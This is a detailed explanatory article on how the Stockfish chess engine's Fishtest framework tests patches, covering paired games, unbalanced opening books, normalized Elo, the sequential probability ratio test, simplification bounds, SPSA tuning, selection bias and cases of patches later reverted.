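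Pairing used to matter much less. Laskos (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found that it reduced the variance by only 12% with 2moves_v1, a collection of fairly balanced openings that Fishtest was using. Michel Van den Bergh wondered whether this reduction came from the openings or from the two engines being nearly identical. He sorted the games from about 150 Fishtest tests by opening, which gave him 40,457 openings with an average of 106 games each. He reported in the same thread that White's advantage varied between openings with a standard deviation of about 72 Elo. A formula that assumed the openings were the only cause had predicted 73, so the openings seem to explain the whole reduction.

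Pairing therefore saves more games when the openings are less balanced. Suppose White's expected score in some opening is ½ + *b*. Each version plays White once, so it has an advantage of *b* in one game and a disadvantage of *b* in the other, and the two cancel in the pair's total. When games are counted singly, they add *b*² to the variance. In the May 2025 test, this extra variance was 0.127 − 0.056 = 0.071, which makes *b* about 0.27, so White scored about 77% from a typical opening. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, Fishtest uses the same comparison to estimate how biased its openings are.

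### Openings that favour one side

The developers choose such lopsided openings because two top engines of similar strength nearly always draw both games from a balanced position, which doesn't help show which is better. An opening book is a collection of starting positions, and in an unbalanced book, one side, usually White, is close to winning in each position. Each version plays the better side once, so the stronger one has a chance to win with White and draw with Black, for a score of 1½–½. If the advantage is too large, though, White wins both games and the score is level again.

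Fishtest's current book is from the UHO ("Unbalanced Human Openings") family, which Stefan Pohl originated. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, reports the results of 39,000 very slow games from one of these books. White won 14,231, Black won 41, and the other 24,728 were draws. Black almost never wins from these positions, so each game tests whether White can convert the advantage into a win.

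Stockfish's *Useful data* compares a balanced opening book with an unbalanced one. Stockfish 17 played 35,840 game pairs from each book against Stockfish 14, which had eight times as much time.

| Result for Stockfish 17 | Balanced book | Unbalanced book |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won | 2,169 | 13,822 |
| Pairs level | 32,949 (92%) | 17,703 (49%) |
| Pairs lost | 722 | 4,315 |

Stockfish 17 won about three times as many pairs as it lost with either book, so by this ratio its advantage was about the same with both. But the unbalanced book produced six times as many pairs with a winner. The Elo difference was 7 with the balanced book and 46 with the unbalanced one.

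A larger Elo difference does not by itself make a test more efficient, because the spread of results may have grown as well. Fishtest therefore uses normalized Elo, or nElo, which divides the edge in score by the standard deviation per game:

nElo = 347 × (score − ½) / standard deviation

The constant only sets the scale. Stockfish 17 scored 51.0% with the balanced book (standard deviation 0.101, 35 nElo) and 56.6% with the unbalanced book (standard deviation 0.236, 97 nElo). The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of nElo, so the balanced book would need nearly eight times as many games to show the difference equally clearly.

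Unbalanced books are less useful for weaker engines, which make enough mistakes to produce wins and losses from level positions. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends balanced books for these engines.

### Comparing books

To compare two books, a developer needs a pair of engines whose order of strength is already known. Stockfish's FAQ recommends playing the current version against itself with extra time for one side. The side with more time should be stronger, and the better book is the one that gives it the higher nElo. The FAQ reports good experiences with 30% more time and 60,000 games per book. The time advantage needs to be large enough to separate the books in a practical number of games, but small enough that the two sides still resemble a patch and its predecessor.

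Playing the current version against an older one would favour the current book, because the developers accepted the patches in between for doing well with that book.

The same method can be used to judge other changes to the test conditions, as long as developers allow for the length of the games. To detect an edge of a given size, the number of games has to grow with the square of the standard deviation divided by the edge, which means in proportion to 1/nElo². Multiplying by the length of a game gives the amount of computing:

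cost of a test ∝ game length / nElo²

A change that doubles the length of each game therefore has to raise nElo by more than 41% to pay for itself.

### Fast games first, then slow ones

The time control sets how long each engine may think. Fishtest's short time control (STC) gives each engine 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and its long time control (LTC) gives 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. A typical game takes one processor core about half a minute at STC and three minutes at LTC.

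Tests with slow games also take more computing because a given improvement tends to make less difference to the results when both engines have more time. Measurements in *Useful data* suggest that making Stockfish 1% faster gains about 2.1 Elo at STC and 1.4 at LTC. If the spread of results were the same at both speeds, detecting the speedup at LTC would take slightly more than twice as many games, each six times as long, or about 13 times as much computing.

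It therefore makes sense to reject most bad patches in fast games and reserve slow games for the promising ones. FauziAkram's patch from May 2025 passed its test at short time control (STC) after 31,648 games, or about 11 days on one core. The test at long time control (LTC) that followed took about a year.

But some good patches fail in fast games. In February 2026 the developers doubled the size of one layer of Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish (2026) reports that in 189,184 games at STC the new network won 49,649 and lost 49,635, and failed the test. At LTC it won 9,833 and lost 9,509, a gain of about 3 Elo, and passed after only 37,902 games. A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which probably hurts more when the engine has little time to search. The developers adopted the new network anyway, giving more weight to the slow games.

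Developers who expect a patch to help mainly in long games can ask for even slower tests, such as three minutes plus 1.8 seconds per move. Developers also use slow games to tune the engine's numerical settings. Fishtest plays a pair of games between two versions whose settings are shifted slightly from the current values in opposite directions, moves the current values a little towards the winner's, and repeats this thousands of times. The developers then test the new values like any other patch. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records one such set of values, which passed tests of 78,172 and 44,360 games.

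Slower games come closer to the way people use engines for serious analysis, but limited computing power restricts how many an individual tester can play. Pohl gives each engine 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and 3,000 games take him five days, even with 31 running at once. The ratings have a margin of error of about 9 points. The six Stockfish development versions from October and November 2026 that he tested all fall within 12 points of one another, so he cannot tell from these results which is strongest.

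## Deciding when the evidence is enough: the sequential test

Pohl decides how many games to play before a match begins. A developer with a new patch cannot choose that number well, because it depends on how much the patch is worth, which the test is meant to measure. If the match is too short, the developer will miss a useful patch, and if it is too long, they will waste weeks of computing on a patch that was plainly bad within hours. A developer who instead watches the score and stops once it looks convincing, without adjusting the statistics, will accept a great many worthless patches.

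### Why watching the score misleads

In a 2010 forum discussion of early stopping, one programmer gave the example of a person who plans to flip a coin 1,000 times. Stopping after 500 flips because he is bored does not bias the result, but stopping as soon as heads are 20 ahead does. A fair coin finishes 1,000 flips with heads at least 20 ahead about 27% of the time, but heads reach that lead at some point about 53% of the time. Robert Hyatt compared this to blackjack players who leave as soon as they are ahead. Leaving then gives them more winning evenings but no edge over the casino.

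Engine testers often quote a "likelihood of superiority" (LOS), an estimate from the wins and losses of how likely it is that the leading version is really stronger. An LOS of 95% takes a lead of 17 wins after 100 decisive games, or 165 after 10,000. Laskos, in *Type I error in LOS based early stopping rule*, worked out how often two equally strong engines would reach a given LOS if the tester started watching at game 50 and stopped as soon as they did:

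| Decisive games planned | Stops at 95% LOS | Stops at 99% LOS | Stops at 99.9% LOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 62% | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 28.9% | 4.8% |
| 30,000 | 82% | 33.9% | 5.4% |

The figures appear to include stops in favour of either engine, so about half of those stops would accept a worthless patch. For 10,000 games at 95%, the chance of accepting one is therefore 38%, while the tester believes it is 5%. The required lead grows with the square root of the number of games, but so do the leads that arise by luck, and a longer match gives them more chances to reach the required size. If the match has no limit, the tester is certain to stop eventually.

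A valid rule that allows early stops has to be stricter later. In the 2010 discussion, a programmer posting as UncombedCoconut shared a program that calculates how much stricter. According to a table in the same thread, a tester who looks only once, after 100 games, can accept a score of 57.5% with a 5% risk of error. When the program made early stops as easy as possible, it let the tester stop at 4–0, but this used up nearly all of the 5% by the tenth game, so after 100 games it required a score of 80%. UncombedCoconut guessed that the most efficient rule would be related to a sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT.

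### Two hypotheses and a running total

Wald (1945) published that test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The developer chooses two specific values, elo0 and elo1, because "better" alone could mean better by any amount. The test then compares the hypothesis that the patch is worth elo0 (H0) with the hypothesis that it is worth elo1 (H1). Typically elo0 is zero and elo1 is a small gain.

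After each result, we divide its probability under H1 by its probability under H0. Multiplying these ratios shows how strongly the results so far favour H1. Adding their logarithms is easier, and the running total is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR.

Take a simplified test that ignores level game pairs. Under H0 the patch wins 50% of the remaining pairs, and under H1 it wins 51%. A won pair is 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 times as probable under H1, so it adds ln 1.02, or 0.0198. A lost pair is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98 times as probable, so it subtracts 0.0202. If the patch wins 5,100 of the first 10,000 pairs, the total is

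LLR = 5,100 × 0.0198 − 4,900 × 0.0202 = 2.0

The results are then about 7.4 (e²) times as probable under H1 as under H0. If the patch had won half the pairs, the LLR would be −2.0, because an even score is evidence against H1, under which the patch wins 51% of pairs.

The test continues until the LLR reaches one of two limits:

lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α))

upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α)

Here α is the risk of accepting the patch when H0 is true, and β is the risk of rejecting it when H1 is true. If both are 5%, the limits are −ln 19 and +ln 19, or about −2.94 and +2.94. The patch passes at the upper limit and fails at the lower one.

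The limit is 19 because this gives a patch a 5% chance of passing if H0 is true. The test stops with a pass only when the results are about 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. This holds for every sequence of results that ends in a pass, so the total probability of passing is also about 19 times as high under H1. A patch passes 95% of the time if H1 is true, so it passes 95%/19 = 5% of the time if H0 is true. This argument works however often the developer looks at the score. Even if a developer removed the lower limit and tested a worthless patch for ever, the chance of its LLR ever reaching 2.94 would be at most 1 in 19. Under the 95% LOS rule, a worthless patch tested for ever would be certain to pass eventually.

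Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the SPRT, whether H0 or H1 is true.

These guarantees hold only if the test runs until it reaches a limit. Michel Van den Bergh, who worked out much of the theory for engine testing, posted a short program for running an SPRT in *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*. A user called Ferdy tried it on an unfinished match in which his new version had won 637 games, lost 559 and drawn 1,271. The program rejected the new version, although its LOS was 98.8%. Ferdy had entered all the losses first, so the LLR passed the lower limit before the program had counted most of the wins, and the program could not change a result once it had reached one. Van den Bergh calculated that the LLR for all the games played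 was 2.40, so the match should have continued.

### Allowing for draws

Wald's test requires the probability of every possible result under each hypothesis. An Elo difference predicts only the average score, which doesn't determine those probabilities. For example, an engine can score 51% against another with many draws or with few.

In *SPRT and Engine testing*, Hair considered assuming a fixed draw rate but rejected the idea because the rate fluctuates in a real match, which would make the limits inaccurate. Fishtest at first predicted draws with a formula that had its own version of the Elo scale. Van den Bergh, who had helped introduce this method, later called it "ridiculously circuitous". A developer who entered a bound of 4.5 on that scale was asking for a gain of perhaps 2.8 ordinary Elo.

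Fishtest now uses a generalized SPRT, which estimates the missing probabilities from the match results. For H0, the server finds the probabilities of the five pair scores that best fit the observed counts while giving the patch a strength of exactly elo0. It does the same for elo1, and the LLR compares how well the two sets fit. According to Stockfish's notes on its statistics, this test behaves like Wald's when the error rates are very small, so at 5% the guarantees are approximate. The developers have checked many of their formulas by simulation.

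The bounds are in nElo, which is the edge in score divided by the standard deviation per game, times 347.4. That constant is 800/ln 10, which makes nElo equal to ordinary Elo for small differences when the standard deviation is 0.5, as it would be between equal engines that never drew. In Stockfish's slow games the standard deviation is 0.236, so 1 nElo is a little less than half an ordinary Elo point. Because the unit includes the standard deviation, the average length of a test depends only on the bounds and the patch's strength in nElo. The developers therefore don't need to choose new bounds when they switch opening books.

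### One patch from start to finish

The patch by FauziAkram from May 2025 made one of the penalties in the search depend on the search depth. Its first test used fast games and bounds of 0 and 2 nElo. It ended after 31,648 games, or 15,824 pairs, and the developers' notes in *Stockfish* give the pair counts:

| Patch's score in the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78 |
| ½ | 3,596 |
| 1 | 8,182 |
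| 1½ | 3,876 |
| 2 | 92 |

The points add up to 15,978 out of 31,648, an average score of 0.50487. That is 0.00487 above an even score, or 3.4 Elo.

The squared distances from a level pair add up to

(78 + 92) × 1 + (3,596 + 3,876) × ¼ = 2,038

Dividing by the number of games gives a variance of 0.0644 per game, and the square root is 0.254. The patch's strength is therefore

347.4 × 0.00487 / 0.254 = 6.7 nElo

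When the differences are this small, a simple formula gives almost the same LLR as the full calculation. Let *N* be the number of games, and let *t*, *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the measured nElo and the two bounds, each divided by 347.4:

LLR ≈ *N* × (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × (*t* − (*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2)

The last factor is positive when the measured strength is above the midpoint between the bounds, which is 1 nElo here. For this test, *t*₀ is 0, *t*₁ is 0.00576 and *t* is 0.01918, so

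LLR ≈ 31,648 × 0.00576 × (0.01918 − 0.00288) = 2.97

This is the value that Fishtest reported, and it is just over the limit of 2.94.

A pair that the patch won 1½–½ added about 0.0113 to the LLR, and a 2–0 win added twice as much. Losses subtracted the same amounts. The patch won 280 more pairs by 1½–½ than it lost, and 14 more by 2–0, which added about 3.5 in total. Every pair also subtracted 0.000033, whatever its result, because a patch worth 2 nElo should outscore its opponent over many games. Over 15,824 pairs, this came to about 0.5.

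The slow test had bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 nElo. After 177,720 games the patch had gained 1.2 Elo, or 2.5 nElo, so it was almost exactly on the upper bound:

LLR ≈ 177,720 × 0.00576 × (0.00720 − 0.00432) = 2.95

The slow test took more than five times as many games because the patch's measured lead over the midpoint was 1 nElo, compared with 5.7 in the fast test. Some of the difference is probably luck, since tests that pass tend to overestimate the gain.

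### How many games the test saves

A match of fixed length needs about 327,000 games to tell 0 from 2 nElo with 5% error rates. The SPRT usually needs far fewer. If we treat the LLR as a random walk, which is accurate when single results barely move it, we get these averages for bounds of 0 and 2:

| True strength of the patch | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −1 nElo | 0.3% | 88,000 |
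| 0 nElo | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 nElo | 50% | 260,000 |
| 2 nElo | 95% | 160,000 |
| 3 nElo | 99.7% | 88,000 |
| 5 nElo | over 99.9% | 44,000 |

A patch midway between the bounds takes longest to test, because its LLR has no average drift toward either limit and reaches one only by chance. Even so, the test is shorter on average than the fixed match. A wrong decision also matters least for these patches, since they gain only about half an ordinary Elo point.

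A single test can still run much longer than the average. In *SPRT questions*, Blass posted one that had reached 233,707 games with bounds of 0 and 4.5. The patch had won 38,339 games and lost 37,483, and its LLR was 0.72. Blass asked whether the same result would pass with a smaller upper bound, and what would happen if developers accepted any patch that passed under at least one of a range of bounds. Trying many bounds on the same games would give a patch extra chances to pass by luck, much as repeatedly checking the LOS does. Developers therefore have to set the bounds before the first game.

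They also have to leave the test alone. Stockfish's guide for contributors allows an exception only for a critical bug found very early on, which the author can fix before resubmitting the patch. Otherwise the server keeps playing games until the patch passes or fails. A failure shown in yellow instead of red means the patch won at least as many games as it lost but didn't gain enough to pass.

### Choosing the bounds

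The average length of a test is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the bounds. Widening the gap from 2 points to 10 cuts the number of games by a factor of 25, but the test then misses small gains. A patch worth 4 points would almost certainly pass with bounds of 0 and 2, but with bounds of 0 and 10 it is below the midpoint and passes only about 36% of the time.

The right bounds depend on how large the improvements are likely to be. The Chess Programming Wiki suggests bounds of 0 and 10 Elo for most engines, 0 and 5 for the top 200, and 0 and 3 for the top 30. The developer of a young engine can still find changes worth 10 Elo or more and doesn't need to play 160,000 games to test each one.

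Larry Kaufman, then working on the engine Komodo, found that the test can be slow to reach a verdict when its bounds don't suit the patch. For *sprt and margin of error*, he had Komodo search eight plies deep against a copy of itself that searched seven, with bounds of −1.5 and 4.5. The test ended only when the deeper version had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. By the usual calculation, its lead was then more than seven times the 95% margin of error. Kaufman thought it "totally ridiculous" that the result would still have counted as undecided one win earlier.

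The test was slow because it compared only two explanations, a tiny loss and a small gain. Such a lopsided score is very unlikely under either, and each win favours the small gain only slightly. Gary Linscott replied that he would choose other bounds if he expected changes worth 60 or 70 Elo. Van den Bergh saw no reason to worry about a few hundred games, since the real savings come from recognising very small differences. Uri Blass estimated that a cleverer test would save at most 10% of the games overall, and he saw some use in the delay. If a patch failed after 1,000 games, he suspected a bug, but if it failed only after 10,000, he thought the idea might work with different numbers.

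In the thread Laskos had started, Blass also made the more basic objection that no stopping rule is best for every kind of patch. If each change either won every game or lost every game, one game would be enough, and an SPRT with Stockfish's bounds would waste nearly a hundred. Another programmer, Álvaro Begué, agreed and proposed calculating the rule that gains the most Elo per game from the typical range of patches, but he hadn't found time to do it.

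Blass is right in principle. For a while Laskos himself stopped his matches at an LOS of 99.9%. His table shows that this rule is fairly safe up to about 30,000 decisive games, and it ends a match sooner when the gain is large. Van den Bergh replied to Laskos that the LOS calculation assumes a gain of 10,000 Elo is as likely as a gain of zero. Nobody knows how the Elo gains of patches are really distributed, so he wanted a method that works for any distribution. The SPRT's error rates don't depend on the distribution, and developers can still use what they know about it when they choose the bounds.

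### Two tests for each patch

Testing every idea in slow games would take a lot of processor time. A worthless patch takes about 160,000 games to fail the fast test, or 56 days on one processor core. It would take about 116,000 games to fail the slow test, but those would take 240 days on the same core. If only the 5% of worthless patches that pass the fast test by luck go on to the slow one, rejecting a worthless patch takes about 68 days on average.

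The second test also removes most of the first one's mistakes, because it uses new games and slightly higher bounds. Suppose a patch has the same strength in nElo at both speeds:

| True strength of the patch | Passes the fast test | Passes the slow test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nElo | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 nElo | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 nElo | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 nElo | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

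Only about one worthless patch in 1,700 passes both tests. Tests this strict also reject most patches worth 1 nElo and nearly a quarter of those worth 2. This tradeoff makes sense if the developers try many more bad ideas than good ones, and if each patch they accept adds code that somebody has to maintain.

### Removing code that no longer helps

Over the years, an engine collects rules that once gained a few Elo. Some stop being useful when the code around them changes, but a developer can't tell which by reading them. Stockfish's developers therefore try deleting a rule and test whether the engine gets worse.

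For these tests, which they call simplifications, the developers use bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 nElo at both speeds. A removal that makes no difference has a 90% chance of passing each test and an 81% chance of passing both. The old code stays only if the results show that it is worth keeping. Chess Programming Wiki points out that this is the mirror image of a test for a new feature, as if the developers were proposing the old code as an addition to the simpler engine.

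In April 2025 Daniel Monroe proposed that the engine stop using one of its records of which moves have worked well after particular earlier moves. The shorter code gained 0.9 Elo over 70,208 fast games. In the slow test it won 122,703 games, lost 122,956 and drew 239,345, a result of −0.18 Elo, or about −0.4 nElo. That is above the midpoint of −0.75, and the LLR reached 2.94 after 485,004 games. The developers removed the code after testing that took nearly three years of processor time.

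Some simplifications take less time. That August, Monroe removed an upper limit on one of the search margins, and the change passed its fast test in 99,840 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1747* (2025).

These bounds let developers delete code without first working out what it does, but some harmful removals still pass. A removal that weakens the engine by 0.5 nElo, or roughly a quarter of an Elo point, has a 46% chance of passing both tests. Twenty such removals would add up to a loss of about 5 Elo. The developers accept this risk because shorter code is easier to understand and improve.

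They don't extend the same tolerance to additions, because about four out of five useless new rules would pass and the code would fill up with them. Stockfish's guide requires approval before anyone uses these bounds for a bug fix or another special case, so that the easier test doesn't become people's "preferred toy".

### Tuning many settings at once

Stockfish's search contains many adjustable numbers, such as how far to reduce the depth of an unpromising line. Testing them one at a time would take far too long, so Fishtest tunes them together using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

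Suppose a developer wants to tune setting A, now 100, and setting B, now 40. For each one the developer chooses a step size, say 10 for A and 4 for B. Fishtest then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a random direction for each setting, for example up for A and down for B.
2. It plays two games between a version with A = 110 and B = 36 and a version with A = 90 and B = 44.
3. It moves each setting a tiny fraction of its step towards the winner's value. If the first version wins one game and draws the other, and the fraction is 0.002, A rises by 0.02 to 100.02 and B falls by 0.008 to 39.992.

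In general, the change in a setting is

change = step × fraction × (wins − losses)

with a minus sign if the version that won had the lower value.

Each of these changes is mostly due to luck. The first version may have won because of A and despite B, or for reasons unrelated to either. But the directions are random each time, so B is as likely to help A's higher value as its lower one, and B's effect on A averages out over tens of thousands of games. Each round takes two games, however many settings the developer is tuning. The step and the size of the updates shrink during the run, so the settings move quickly at first and then settle. This schedule depends on the planned number of games, so the developer can't change that number later.

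Using the method takes some judgement. If the step is too small, the two versions play almost identically and the settings only drift at random. The guide advises developers to abandon a run if the values have barely moved after a few thousand games. Tuning many settings together adds random changes. A setting that seldom affects the engine's play may hardly move.

The tuned values still have to pass an SPRT, but nobody has to explain why a particular setting ended up at one value. In April 2025 FauziAkram submitted a set of values tuned for very slow games. They passed one test after 12,800 games and another after 14,402, with measured gains of 6.7 and 5.8 Elo. FauziAkram then removed an unrelated change and retested the values, which passed after 25,584 games with a measured gain of 3.7 Elo.

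### What people still decide

Developers come up with the ideas for patches, and a poorly chosen test can hide what a patch does. In May 2025 Shawn Xu simplified the rule that decides which stored positions Stockfish overwrites when its memory table fills up. In a normal fast game, the table may never be full enough for the rule to matter. The change passed an ordinary fast test, but Xu also ran a fast and a slow test with heavy demand for space in the table. A developer has to know what the code is for to think of running those extra tests.

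The maintainers also decide whether a gain is worth the extra code. A patch that passes both tests probably makes the engine stronger, but it may still be hard to read or fail on some types of processor, and a simpler version might do as well. The maintainers ask authors to explain the reasoning behind a change and to suggest what others might try next.

Games are of little use for testing some changes. Rewriting code only for clarity should leave the benchmark signature unchanged, and a match can at most reveal a crash or a slowdown. For a trivial speedup, the maintainers want timings from several machines showing a gain of around 0.5%, because code that runs faster on one processor may run slower on another. Clarity is partly a matter of taste, and the guide's advice to contributors is not to take a rejection personally and to move on to their next idea.

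## How testing misleads, and the safeguards against it

An SPRT limits the risk of error in a single test. It does not protect against a developer testing twenty versions of the same idea, or against a patch that helps only under the test's conditions. Stockfish's developers have run into both problems and added rules to deal with them.

### Thousands of tries

The Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15 and kept the best 200. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games that year, or about 77,000 per change. The new version was 36 Elo stronger than Stockfish 14.

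With so many attempts, some worthless changes will pass by luck. Suppose all 13,000 were worthless, and each had a 5% chance of passing the fast test and a 5% chance of passing the slow one. The number that got through both would be

13,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 32

On these assumptions, luck explains at most about 32 of the 200. The calculation treats the two tests as independent and every change as a proposed improvement. It doesn't apply to simplifications, because the tests are meant to pass most removals that make no difference.

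For proposed improvements, the true number is probably well below 32. Today's slow test has higher bounds and passes only 1.2% of worthless patches, which would bring the figure down to about 8. Many patches also weaken the engine, and these pass even less often. In Deberger's thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (2020), Michel Van den Bergh wrote that the gains of submitted patches had, some time earlier, roughly followed a normal distribution with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1. In that distribution, 84% of patches weaken the engine and about 2%, or 300 out of 13,000, gain more than 1 Elo.

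The risk is greater when a developer keeps adjusting one idea until some version passes. If the idea is worthless and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes the fast test is 23% with five versions and 64% with twenty. Stockfish's FAQ therefore gives a general limit of four or five tries, as a compromise between exploring an idea and limiting its chances of passing by luck. According to the FAQ, developers should also check first whether someone has already run the same test.

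Developers may also bundle two patches that failed with positive or nearly positive scores, and test them as one. A patch worth 1 nElo has only a 9% chance of passing both standard tests, but two such patches together would have a 77% chance if their effects add together.

But each new combination of failed patches is another chance to pass by luck. Ten failed patches can form 1,013 bundles of two or more, and some would probably pass. The rules allow no more than two patches in a bundle, which reduces the number to 45. Each patch in a bundle must also be trivial, such as a change to one number, so a patch that adds a new idea has to pass alone.

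### Why accepted patches look better than they are

Even when a patch helps, its measured gain in the test it passed is probably too high. Suppose there are 90 patches, of which 60 have no effect on strength and 30 gain 2 Elo. In each group, luck makes a third of the patches measure 2 Elo too low and a third measure 2 Elo too high, and the rest measure correctly. The developer keeps every patch with a measured gain of at least 2 Elo.

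| True gain | Measured −2 | Measured 0 | Measured 2 (kept) | Measured 4 (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Elo | 20 patches | 20 patches | 20 patches | none |
| 2 Elo | none | 10 patches | 10 patches | 10 patches |

The measured gains of the 40 accepted patches add up to 100 Elo, but their true gains add up to only 40. This overestimate, called selection bias, comes from counting only the patches that passed. The measurements themselves are fair, since across all 90 patches they add up to the correct total of 60 Elo.

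An SPRT can greatly exaggerate a gain when it ends early. With bounds of 0 and 2 nElo, a patch that passes after 100,000 games must have a measured gain of about 3 nElo, while one that passes after 10,000 games must have a measured gain of about 19. A patch worth 3 nElo that passes after 10,000 games because of a lucky start will therefore be recorded as a gain of about 19.

To measure how much Stockfish has improved, the developers run a regression test, a match between the current version and a fixed earlier release. They have already chosen the patches by then, so the luck in the original tests doesn't carry over into the new games. According to the FAQ, the gain in this match is typically smaller than the sum of the gains the individual patches seemed to bring.

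Such a test also needs many games. In 2025 Jouni Uski played a development version of Stockfish from the end of August against Stockfish 17.1, which was five months older. The older version won 200.5 to 199.5, and Uski concluded in *Stockfish 5 months progress?* that there had been no progress. Uri Blass replied that 400 games are too few to detect a small gain, and he was right, since the margin of error is about 16 Elo. But Uski also cited a regression test of 60,000 games and an outside test of 20,000, and neither showed progress. The margin for 60,000 games is about 1.3 Elo, so the patches accepted in those months produced very little measurable gain in total, whatever they had gained in their own tests.

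The developers advise against reading too much into one disappointing regression test. One result in 20 will fall outside its 95% margin, and the difference between two such tests has an error of 2 to 3 Elo. According to the FAQ, these tests are meant to track progress, because harmful patches are very unlikely to get past the earlier tests. But a regression test did catch some harmful patches in January 2020.

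### The patches that Stockfish took back

That month the Stockfish team announced with version 11 that Fishtest had switched to new SPRT bounds "to increase the chance of catching Elo gainers". The new bounds were −1 and 3 Elo for the fast test and 0 and 2 for the slow test. On 28 January the developers accepted a patch by Guenther Demetz that changed how the engine rewards certain promising moves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200128-1528* (2020) records that it passed after only 13,302 fast games and 15,797 slow ones. The patch gained nearly 4 Elo in each test.

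Three days later Joost VandeVondele removed this patch and four others. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) reproduces the explanation that a regression test had shown Stockfish getting weaker. The developers had then tested removing each patch separately, in fast and in slow games. In all ten tests, the version without the patch won more games than it lost. Without Demetz's patch, Stockfish scored about 1 Elo better in fast games and 2 Elo better in slow ones. Removing all five patches at once gained about 5 Elo over 7,829 slow games, and a new regression test gave a neutral result.

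VandeVondele wrote that the developers would make the bounds stricter because of the experience. The arithmetic supports that decision. In January 2020 the fast test had bounds of −1 and 3. A worthless patch is a quarter of the way from the lower bound to the upper one, which gives it a 19% chance of passing that test. About one worthless patch in 107 would get through both tests, or about 120 out of 13,000, compared with one in 1,700 today.

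On the forum, the programmer lucasart first blamed "pervasive p-hacking", meaning retrying until something passes, and the misuse of simplifications. Another user pointed out that the five patches had passed as improvements. lucasart then complained that the fast test provided "almost no filtering" and wondered whether the new method of counting game pairs was correct, because the tests had ended so quickly. Van den Bergh answered that anyone could check the method by simulation and posted a program to do it.

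The loose bounds may not be the whole explanation. If the patches of the time followed Van den Bergh's distribution, only about 4% of those that passed both tests would have been worthless or harmful, so five at once would be very unlikely. Deberger raised the possibility that people had been wrong to assume, for over a decade, that the gains from small, unrelated changes generally add up. The removal tests can't rule out a clash between patches. Each test removed one patch and left the other four in, so a patch that interfered with the others would look just as bad as one that had never helped.

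The developers soon reverted two more patches, both already in Stockfish 11. They had added one of them, a bonus for a king that advances into enemy territory, twelve days before the release.

### Patches that suit the opening book

A patch can also pass because the test openings happen to suit it. Suppose it helps in sharp positions with castled kings and hurts in quiet endgames. If the test book leads mostly to sharp positions, the patch will pass, and more games from the same book will only confirm the result. Over hundreds of patches, the engine adapts to the book. According to the FAQ, patches may do less well when the developers retest them with a different book.

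Matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 show how much the book can matter. In one set of fast games, Stockfish's developers gave version 14 six times as long as version 17:

| Result for Stockfish 17 | Unbalanced book | Balanced book |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won | 9,895 | 3,315 |
| Pairs level | 17,826 | 28,312 |
| Pairs lost | 8,119 | 4,213 |

Stockfish 17 was the stronger player with one opening book and the weaker with the other. Each match had 35,840 game pairs, so luck can't explain the reversal.

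Overfitting to the unbalanced book would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement in the play that unbalanced positions require. The effect also depends on the speed of the games, since the slow matches described earlier gave about the same ratio of won to lost pairs with both books.

The FAQ says tests have shown several times that this adaptation favours the current book in matches against an older version. The time-handicap matches described earlier avoid this problem because both players have adapted equally to the book.

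### Gains that depend on thinking time

FauziAkram's tuned settings from May 2026 passed their tests of 78,172 and 44,360 very long games with gains of about 1.4 and 2.4 Elo. Next Chess Move also records a loss of 1.5 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5, over 55,742 games at the short time control. The settings probably made the engine slightly weaker in fast games, but the developers accepted them anyway.

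An earlier set of values shows a clearer difference. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026), FauziAkram's values from February gained about 4 and 3 Elo in two very long tests. A third test, labelled "Verify Elo loss at STC", ended after 17,504 fast games with a loss of more than 5 Elo. If these values had gone through the standard procedure, its fast test would almost certainly have rejected them.

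Speed is one reason why this happens, because a slowdown costs more in fast games than in slow ones. Suppose a new network makes the engine 4% slower, and its better evaluation is worth 7 Elo at either speed. At the earlier estimates of 2.1 and 1.4 Elo per 1% of speed, the net effect is

fast games: 7 − 4 × 2.1 = −1.4 Elo

slow games: 7 − 4 × 1.4 = +1.4 Elo

A network from August 2026 behaved much like this. Its author, tony, had changed the training method mainly to save computing, and was surprised to get a network that was slower but evaluated positions better. The results come from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), with the gains calculated from the scores:

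| Test | Games | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short time control | 376,800 | −0.6 Elo |
| Long time control | 288,570 | +0.4 Elo |
| Very long | 139,242 | +1.0 Elo |
| Longest | 71,720 | +1.7 Elo |
| Short, with speed factored out | 22,812 | +3.6 Elo |

For the last test, the developers limited each engine by the number of positions it searched instead of by the clock. The network then did well even in short games, so the slowdown had caused its earlier failure there. The developers adopted the network.

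Speed can't be the reason when a patch only changes numbers that take no longer to compute. Those numbers affect which lines the engine searches and how deeply, and the best values presumably depend on whether the engine has a fraction of a second or several seconds per move. A comment in Stockfish's source code acknowledges this problem, stating that the values marked with an asterisk "have proven non-linear scaling" and are optimised for games of 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move or longer. Anyone who changes them, or adds a similar condition, has to test at those time controls.

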